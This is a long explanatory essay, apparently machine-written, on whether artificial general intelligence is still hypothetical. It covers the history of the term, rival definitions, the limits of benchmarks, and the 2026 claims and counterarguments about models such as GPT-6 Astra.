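# Is artificial general intelligence still hypothetical? The dispute, the saturation of benchmarks, and new ways to measure generality

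## What AGI means and what it is to call it hypothetical

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single artificial intelligence (AI) system that can reason, learn and solve problems at a human level across roughly the range of subjects a person can. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as a chess program or a spam filter, which handles one kind of task. For most of the term's history, AGI meant something nobody had built, and reference works still introduce it as "hypothetical". That description is now in dispute. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched its GPT-6 Astra model with the phrase "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. Critics disagree with them partly about what the systems can do and partly about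 what "AGI" means.

### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) argued that fully automated arms production would make a stand-off between equal powers unstable, because each side would fear falling behind in a build-up lasting days. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to name the kind of AI that could run such production. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace people in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious. He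 also expected them to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to skip the stage of human equivalence as they advanced.

Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, and others coined it again about five years later. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book by people who still wanted to build machines with broad abilities. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that he thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

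A small field grew up around the name. Goertzel and his colleague Bruce Klein organised a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and a yearly conference followed from 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Goertzel said the workshop showed him how many researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them because they feared for their reputations.

The people who introduced the term AGI were reacting against the success of single-purpose systems, above all Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), describes the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard it as an insult. In her view,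 it implied that some colleagues were doing serious work while others were wasting their time on games, and some of the supposedly narrow projects later helped to advance machine intelligence.

Goertzel avoided the older label "strong AI" for two reasons. Its opposite is "weak AI", which is an odd name for a program that can beat a world champion. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Gubrud and Goertzel both defined AGI by what a system can do. Some people now read consciousness into the term anyway, which is one source of confusion in the current dispute.

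### The main kinds of definition

Neither coinage specified how capable a system must be, at which tasks, or compared with whom. People have since defined these criteria in several ways.

One approach defines intelligence without reference to human beings. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter treat it as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and they give that idea a mathematical form. The result is a scale with no natural point at which a system becomes an AGI.

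Reference works most often define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds human beings at cognitive tasks. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, ask which tasks and which people this means. A system might beat the average adult at every task without beating the best specialist at any. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to be more exact in 2023 by defining levels from "emerging" to "superhuman", but as Scientific American notes, they specified neither the tasks nor a way of establishing the human comparison. The word "cognitive" also narrows the definition by excluding physical tasks. Mitchell says that common definitions dropped these once it became clear that robots would go on struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of mental tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

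A third kind of definition is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires both breadth and independence, since a system that needs a person to direct every step is not highly autonomous. Bergmann and Downie object that the definition leaves out abilities whose market value is hard to state, such as emotional intelligence. They also ask whether a system can be said to outperform people at a job that law or custom prevents it from doing. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes newer company principles that put less weight on AGI.

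Finally, some researchers define AGI by how a system learns. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires a skill nobody has taught it. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 an AGI, treats his view as one of the main rivals to OpenAI's. On this account, an AGI would pick up any skill from about as little experience as a person needs, and a large stock of knowledge would not count.

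The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A system might do most office jobs better than the people who hold them because its makers trained it on millions of examples of each job, but need millions more to learn a new one. It would come close to OpenAI's charter definition and fail Chollet's. A system that learns as quickly as a bright child but has been running for only a week would meet Chollet's definition but not OpenAI's, because it would not yet outperform anyone at paid work.

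Breadth and level of ability are separate things. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser (2026) gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), which were general but could barely put a sentence together. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser quotes, argues that AGI arrived once machines had language. Musser thinks that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Any claim that AGI does or does not exist therefore depends on the definition used.

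### Three meanings of "hypothetical"

In late November 2026, well after the September declarations, a widely read online encyclopedia still opened its entry by calling AGI a hypothetical type of AI that matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks. EBSCO's *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, a reference article for students, uses the phrase "theoretical form" and says that nobody had achieved AGI as of 2023. Even Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, a report on the declarations themselves, describes the AGI era as "a hypothetical scenario".

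Wording like this is good evidence of how people use the term but weak evidence about the machines, because reference entries change slowly and their editors mostly follow other people's usage. It is also ambiguous, because people use "hypothetical" for three different claims. The IBM explainer, last revised in July 2026, makes all three when it calls AGI a "hypothetical stage" in the development of machine learning, then an "abstract goal", and then reports that experts have "no consensus" on what would qualify.

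Calling a technology hypothetical most plainly means that no instance of it exists yet. A space elevator is hypothetical in this sense. So was the light sail, which uses the pressure of sunlight to push a spacecraft, until Japan flew one on its IKAROS probe in 2010. A single working example is enough to make the word false, but this was easy to judge for the light sail because everyone already agreed on what a light sail was.

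People can also mean that no agreed test could show that an AGI exists. The problem is then with the concept, and better machines will not solve it. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, writes that AI researchers hotly debate what AGI means, and even "whether it means anything coherent at all". Two people who share her doubt could watch the same system work for a year and still have no common way to decide whether it qualifies. The lack of a definition was also part of the objection to Huang. The psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), complained that Huang had declared victory without one.

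In its remaining use, "hypothetical" describes an idealised concept that people can use in theory and planning without an actual example, as physicists use frictionless surfaces. Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, grants that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some problems than at others. Complete generality is then a limit that systems can approach. The concept can still be useful in practice. In 2018, when nobody thought AGI existed, OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

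An idealised concept is harder to plan with when money depends on it. According to Huxiu, under an earlier agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI. In 2025 the two companies added an independent panel to check any such declaration, and in April 2026 they replaced the trigger with fixed dates. When a reporter asked in September whether OpenAI was now formally declaring AGI, its president, Greg Brockman, said the word no longer affected the Microsoft deal and had become more of a mission-level idea.

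A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Marcus thinks no instance exists, but he doesn't think the question is untestable. He has published a ten-point definition, and by his count Astra meets one or two of the points. Someone who judges that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter will say an instance exists, but can still agree with Goertzel that a perfectly general intelligence is an idealisation, because the charter requires only the ability to do most paid work.

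If there is no agreed test for AGI, a sceptic who says it does not exist yet has no agreed way to show this. He may honestly apply a criterion of his own, but he cannot expect someone with a different criterion to accept the result. The psychologist Alison Gopnik avoids this difficulty by making a stronger claim. She told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", since different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities work against each other. If she is right, no future machine could be an AGI, and it is a little misleading to call AGI hypothetical, because the word suggests that someone could build it.

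### What a test score can show

Arguments over whether an AGI exists tend to rely on scores from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark could consist of 100 multiple-choice questions from an old bar exam, the test that licenses lawyers, with one point for each right answer. An AI model that answered 90 questions correctly would score 90.

A score of 90 means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same questions. The choice of group matters, because 90 might be ordinary for practising lawyers and astonishing for randomly chosen members of the public.

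One also needs to know the harness, the software around the model during the test, which determines what the model sees, remembers and can use. The same model might score 97 if it could search a copy of the statutes. The harness can make a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the same Astra model scored 99.9% with a harness that let it keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% with the standard harness, which discards that reasoning after every move. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments, so whether Astra matches people or falls well behind them depends on the harness.

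The score may also be affected by contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. The bar exam in the example is old, so its questions and answers have probably been on public web pages for years, and companies train their models on very large amounts of web text. Some of the 90 points may come from recall, and the score alone is not enough to tell how many.

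Fresh questions would deal with that but would not establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users take it to measure. A bar exam does not test most of what lawyers do, but it works tolerably well for people because a person who can answer the questions can usually learn to do the rest. Mitchell argues that we cannot assume the same of a machine, so an equal score does not mean that it can do what a person with that score could do. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-3, expressed a similar reservation about its own benchmark. It said that Astra's result did not prove AGI, because the environments are closed and rule-bound in a way the real world is not.

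Suppose next year's model scores 99 on the bar exam, and three competing models do too. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the ceiling to distinguish the best systems. A believer will say that the machines have mastered the subject, while a sceptic will say that the test has no hard enough questions left. Many of the tests that researchers built to track progress towards AGI have also saturated, some within a year or two of publication. Does such fast progress make it false to call AGI hypothetical?

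## The case that AGI already exists

People who think AGI exists rely mainly on arguments other than rising benchmark scores. The more careful of them begin by defining "general", and their best-known early argument dates from 2023, when chatbots still got simple sums wrong.

### Range and skill

That year, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and the Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig claimed that ChatGPT and its rivals had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged the models' faults, including made-up court cases. But they distinguished breadth of ability from level of ability and argued that the models already had the breadth. A system with no faults, not even those people share, would be a superintelligence, which they considered a separate project.

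Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and awkward to use by later standards. It still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it with sequences, loops and conditional instructions, which was not possible with predecessors such as the Differential Analyzer. They expect people to look back on the 2023 models in the same way, as flawed but already general.

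Describing a new task to a language model in plain words is the counterpart of programming a computer. The essay gives the example of asking for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". Engineers building a narrow system have to choose its task beforehand and collect labelled examples, whereas a model that can follow a description can attempt tasks its designers never thought of. The essay also cites the range of topics, tasks, languages and media that the models handle, but its argument depends mostly on this ability to pick up a task from the prompt.

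Agüera y Arcas told Musser that training on text produces such range because language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. To predict the next word of any text, a model has to learn a good deal about the world as well as grammar. Agüera y Arcas holds that language and reasoning are less cleanly separated in a language model than in people, who can still do mathematics and play chess after losing their language to brain damage.

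The comparison with ENIAC is weaker in one respect. Alan Turing had defined general-purpose computing exactly: a universal machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, if it has a description of that machine. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence. Nobody has a comparable definition of a universal thinker, so the models had no exact line to cross. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly concede this when they say that general intelligence should be scored on many dimensions instead of with a single yes or no. But they insist on a real break between systems that perform set tasks and systems that take on new ones. That break is hard to deny, though it leaves open how well a system must do the new tasks to count as intelligent.

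### The argument from ordinary people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in the journal *Nature*, answered that a system must do about as well as people do, and that current large language models already do. The four of them work at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. Step by step, their argument runs as follows:

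1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and clear cases, above all people, show how much is sufficient.
2. People have it although they make mistakes, cannot do every cognitive task and are not superintelligent. It does not require a humanlike mind either, since an alien could have it.
3. We recognise it in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should accept the same kind of evidence from machines.
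4. Current language models show at least as much breadth and depth as we ask of individual people.
5. The best explanation is that they have general intelligence too.

Breadth here means ability across areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing work in these areas well, not just producing something on the subject.

The authors sort the evidence about current models into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an account for their university. The lowest is the Turing-test level, which requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. In a March 2025 experiment by another group at San Diego, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance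 at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The top, superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February 2026 the authors judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They argue that general intelligence shouldn't require the third, because hardly any human reaches it.

They answer most objections by pointing to someone intelligent who lacks the supposedly essential feature. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models also need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. As for models not setting their own goals, neither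 did the Oracle of Delphi, if it is imagined as a system that answers correctly whenever asked.

These replies are more convincing individually than together. Someone can lack any one of the features and still be intelligent, but it doesn't follow that a system lacking all of them is clearly intelligent. Hawking, for example, relied on technology, but as Will Conner points out in the Daily Nous discussion, he had a body and pursued his own goals.

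The last step of the argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains what has been observed. In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table, which stores a good answer to every possible question, could converse perfectly without being intelligent at all. He concludes that we should also consider where the behaviour came from. A shopper can usually recognise fruit by sight, but should stop relying on sight after learning that people have spent years making convincing imitations.

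Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, goes further and argues that the known mechanism of a language model, the statistical prediction of the next piece of text, already explains its behaviour without any need to invoke intelligence. By the same reasoning, a complete neuroscience would seem to show that people are not intelligent either. It is also doubtful that the mechanism explains as much as he claims. Engineers know what they trained a model to do, but Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego authors, says that they do not understand why the result is so capable.

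Maudlin's objection is the better one. As he acknowledges, a table of the required size would not fit in the visible universe, so it is not a serious alternative explanation of how a real model works. But the origin of the behaviour does matter. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that engineers optimise language models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so it is circular to treat that appearance as evidence of thought. This is a good reason to discount the conversational tier, but a much weaker reason to discount the expert tier, because a proof is right or wrong however it reads. Salvaggio makes an allowance for programming because code either runs or fails, so acting like a programmer differs little from being one.

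In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) denies that behaviour is relevant at all. He thinks computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. However good their output becomes, he regards it as simulation, just as a stage magician's methods can only simulate magic. If he is right, no test result could count for or against intelligence in a computer. This is an objection to AGI as such, so it would apply even to a system that did every job on earth.

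### Which human?

Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks "that a human can do". This could mean the tasks one person can do, or all the tasks that people can do between them. On the second reading, a system would have to prove theorems like a number theorist, diagnose rare rashes like a dermatologist and interpret between Finnish and Korean. No person can do all that, so no person would have general intelligence. Since people are the clearest example of general intelligence we know, the second reading must be wrong. Chen concludes that current models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do.

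One commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), another discussion among philosophers, thought that the authors set the bar low when it suited them. A model has access to far more data, memory and energy than any person, and the commenter would expect a human with those resources to do at least as well. The commenter likened calling the result human-level intelligence to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. This objection is strong if intelligence depends on how much a system makes of its resources, which is close to François Chollet's view, but it doesn't apply if intelligence depends only on what the system can do.

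The phrase "as intelligent as some person" is also ambiguous, because a model may equal some person at each task without equaling any one person at every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. Such a model would beat everyone at some tasks and lose to nearly everyone at others, so it would not really match anyone. Chen and colleagues can reply that general intelligence allows for gaps, as it does in people. But then someone has to decide which gaps are too large, and Chen and colleagues hold that there is no bright line and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

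### The declarations of September 2026

Company heads received more attention than the philosophers but gave fewer reasons. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. When reporters asked Greg Brockman whether this was the arrival of AGI, he replied, "I think it might be about this model". Fried reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

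He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the launch. He said "we're into the AGI era now", and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a forecast of when most people will agree to use the word, and they could have quite different reasons for using it. He also called AGI "this blurry thing", and said OpenAI had at first expected a point when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, but it had not happened like that at all.

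Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he was referring to Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) contrasts his post with a call the same day from OpenAI's chief scientist for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Anyone who believed Huang would also have good reason to be cautious. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. TechSpot (2026) recalls that he based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and remarks that both times he sounded as if he was trying to sell more chips.

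Neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The AGI Society, a research association linked to the yearly AGI conference, pointed this out a week after the launch and tried to supply what was missing. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares the public results for Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades.

Besides its results on ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate ordinary computer software. It scored lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work (57.9%), and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions (57.2%, with tools). The Society accepts these results as evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

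Other dimensions had no direct results. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a system can originate something that its designers cannot explain from its design. The older proposals also include the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the Employment Test, in which it has to do the jobs that people do for pay. A high score in mathematics is a poor predictor of how a system would do on either.

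The Society also raises the question of which system a claim is about. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A correct proof would come at least close to what Chen and colleagues reserve for their superhuman tier. But according to OpenAI, an unreleased model stronger than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra's part was to formalise and verify it. A company's systems may do remarkable things between them without any one system having all the abilities.

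The Society concludes that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher whom ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, interviewed about Astra, suspects that there will never be a single test because AGI is meant to be general. Chen and colleagues would agree, and would add that there is no single test for people either, so the lack of one does not refute their argument. It is a bigger problem for Huang, who gave no argument for his claim and has a commercial interest in it because he sells AI chips.

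### From a person to an AGI

The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that current models are as intelligent as some ordinary person to the conclusion that they are AGI. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the *Nature* commentary, complains that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind humanlike androids such as C-3PO from *Star Wars* and Commander Data from *Star Trek*. A reader who hears that AGI exists will probably infer much more than that a program has broad and respectable abilities.

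Agüera y Arcas blames this on a change in what the word means. He told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. He is right that the older definitions did not require consciousness, but they were demanding in other ways. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition described AGI that could replace people in running a factory or planning a battle, and OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous" systems. Chen and colleagues concede that present models do not form independent goals and typically act only when a user gives them a task. They may be right that intelligence does not require autonomy, but that would not show that AGI exists in the charter's sense.

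Asking for the same evidence from machines as from people raises a further problem. We credit a stranger with general intelligence after a few minutes of sensible talk because we already know that she will remember the conversation tomorrow and could learn a new job in a few months. Exam results raise the same problem. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that the models of 2023 were not fit to practise law, although they could pass the exams. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, likewise denies that success on benchmarks entails general intelligence. The fair course is to test a machine directly for the abilities we can take for granted in a person.

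Learning on the job is one of these. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that AGI might have to be a model that learns continuously, which today's models do only by writing notes to themselves. Brockman thought the method was a detail as long as the system can learn from its user and adapt, and he said notes had taken the models much further than almost anyone expected. His answer is reasonable, and it means the objection can be tested by checking whether a model with six months of notes has improved as much as an employee with six months of experience.

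Defenders' more general reply is that people set new criteria whenever a machine meets the old ones. Musser describes how researchers redrew the boundary between machine and human after programs won at chess, then at Go, and again when chatbots arrived. Chen and colleagues complain that people now demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, none of which we require of one another. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that a critic may doubt whether a method will work, but should drop that doubt once a system built by that method passes a well-constructed test. They say a critic who thinks passing is not enough should amend the test, rather than accept the result and then add that the system must also work in a certain way inside.

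The complaint is fair against people who change their standard only when a machine is about to meet it, but some of the changes were corrections. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level. Deep Blue did it without general intelligence, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves class it as narrow. Standards have also been lowered, since an argument that sets aside autonomy and learning efficiency relies on a less demanding standard for AGI than several older definitions did.

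The best protection against moving standards is to fix them in advance. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage did this by listing ten tasks and saying that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI. If so, most people would fail the test too, and Chen and colleagues would say that it cannot be a test of general intelligence.

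## The case that AGI is still hypothetical

People who call AGI hypothetical may mean that today's systems cannot yet do enough, that test results are poor evidence of intelligence, or that a computer could only ever imitate thought. A better model could soon disprove the first claim, but nothing a computer did would disprove the third. Critics often make several of these claims in the same essay, so it is hard to tell what would change their minds.

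### What almost anyone can do and AI cannot

Early in 2026, users of X began saying that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 were already AGI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, disagreed in *Do we already have AGI?*. He checked them against four prominent definitions and thought that no system met any of the four. Google DeepMind's "competent" level requires a system to match the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, requires it to be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A group that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compares systems with people on ten abilities. The fourth definition is from OpenAI's charter.

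He granted that the models had superhuman recall and wrote expert-level code on tasks lasting several hours. But he thought they were worse than almost all people at some ordinary things. They could not manage a project lasting more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They often failed at simple web navigation and dealt badly with scammers when running a vending machine. They could not learn from more than about a week of experience, and children played Pokémon better than they did.

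The words "almost all people" matter because few adults have these particular gaps. Chen and colleagues allow for gaps in general intelligence because every person has some. But it is hard to treat gaps this rare like a clever person's inability to draw, especially when most jobs involve work that lasts more than two days.

Some defenders reply that the models are already intelligent enough and lack only scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent. Todd doubts this, and adds that if nobody has built the right scaffolding, nobody has built AGI. He also thinks using the term too early is harmful. A system that can do almost everything a person can would act less like a tool and more like a huge number of extra workers, but people who believe AGI is already here may conclude that it matters little. This is a good reason to use the term carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether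 current systems are AGI.

A system that did these things about as well as an ordinary adult would refute Todd, and systems can already do some of them that well. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI forecasting, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June a newer Anthropic model, Fable, finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which the blog considers close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need. For some programming, models are also no longer limited to tasks that take a couple of days. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models often complete enormous software projects when the results are easy and cheap to check.

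Todd's point about messy projects has held up better. In August, Planned Obsolescence described it as uncertain whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, and a wedding for 100 as clearly still out of reach. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The models still struggle with this kind of work. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed about one task in four on a University of California, Berkeley benchmark built from the assignments of working professionals. These reports came out before GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may be smaller now.

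Todd has since said that he underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score had reached 94% by September. His earlier essay had called AI weaker than human experts at novel research, which is no longer safe to say about mathematics.

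Two veterans of the AGI field still found something missing after Astra's release. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first objection is odd, since a system that could do everything Goertzel can do would be at least at human level. The second is more serious, but it depends on what creativity means. Models have it if it means finding a proof that nobody had found, but such proofs don't settle the matter if it means inventing a new field or asking a question that nobody had thought to ask. Goertzel also complained that models cannot learn on the job. That claim is easier to test, because a model's progress can be compared with a new employee's.

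Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. He imagines a system that is more compact than a person and has read far less, yet learns and reasons better. People do not meet that standard either, so it is an ideal rather than a minimum requirement. A fairer standard would require a system to reach human level after training on about as much text as a person reads or hears by adulthood, and a model that did so would meet his objection.

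The comparison is less clear for computing power. Planned Obsolescence estimates that a child's brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, while a leading model needs perhaps 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> for each token (a word or piece of a word). By that measure, Fable learned Pokémon with less computation than a child would need. But the estimate leaves out the computation used to train Fable, which is a large part of Bach's complaint.

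### Benchmarks and flexible competence

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argue that people who announce AGI have confused success on benchmarks with the ability to cope when conditions change. A benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and companies increasingly train models on the tests themselves or on data made to resemble them. The three authors cite medical studies in which models became unstable after minor changes to the task but stayed accurate even without key inputs, which suggests that they were not using those inputs properly.

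They also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour, so the performance of language models should be interpreted with caution. In a 1964 experiment, the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but it does not follow that pigeons can reason flexibly about anything else.

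Their main evidence that models and people judge differently is *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote. The researchers gave six models the home pages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates sites against explicit editorial standards. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, and two models wrongly rejected about a third of them. With only a site's web address, Gemini still scored 0.78 on a standard measure of accuracy, down from 0.86, so the models may have been relying more on the sites' reputations than on the pages themselves.

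The researchers then recruited 50 Italian speakers with no training in fact-checking. Each volunteer picked five of six criteria, ranked them, and judged whether each of six Italian news sites was reliable. AI agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure, and the two groups could be compared on 27 sites. Both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also gave considerable weight to whether a site disclosed its owners, while the volunteers often put this last and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The agents identified every unreliable site but rejected many reliable ones. The volunteers' judgments had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

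This is decent evidence that models and people use different criteria, but poor evidence that people judge better. The volunteers did about as well as chance, and professional fact-checkers also look at who owns a site. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus write that the human evaluators lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when the evidence was thin, while the models answered confidently. But the volunteers had to answer yes or no, and the study's main text reports no measure of confidence. The study also used models that were old by 2026. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on judging the logic of comments about news headlines. Being told whether a human or an AI had written a comment biased people's judgements more than the models'.

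Recent results in mathematics have made another of the essay's premises out of date. The essay dismissed AI proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. In October, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #189*. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 (Zvi, *AI #196*). The essay also said, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, that the earlier proofs mostly recombined existing techniques at speed. That objection is harder to assess, because much good human mathematics also recombines existing techniques.

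Their economic evidence is inconclusive, because even a very capable system would produce much the same figures if firms were slow to reorganise around it. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. Todd points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July, sooner than skilled forecasters had expected. But he agrees that large effects on employment and national income have not appeared.

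None of this refutes the essay's central claim, because a proof is unusually easy to check and tells us little about how a model would run a café. The essay requires robustness across environments, reliable performance on unfamiliar problems and the independent pursuit of goals, all of which can be observed. A single system that moved between unfamiliar jobs without special tuning, kept its goals for months and caught its own mistakes would refute the claim. Astra's high score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is a step in that direction, though the foundation that runs the test declined to call Astra an AGI. Anyone who still objected that such a system worked in the wrong way inside would need to say what the right way is and how to recognise it.

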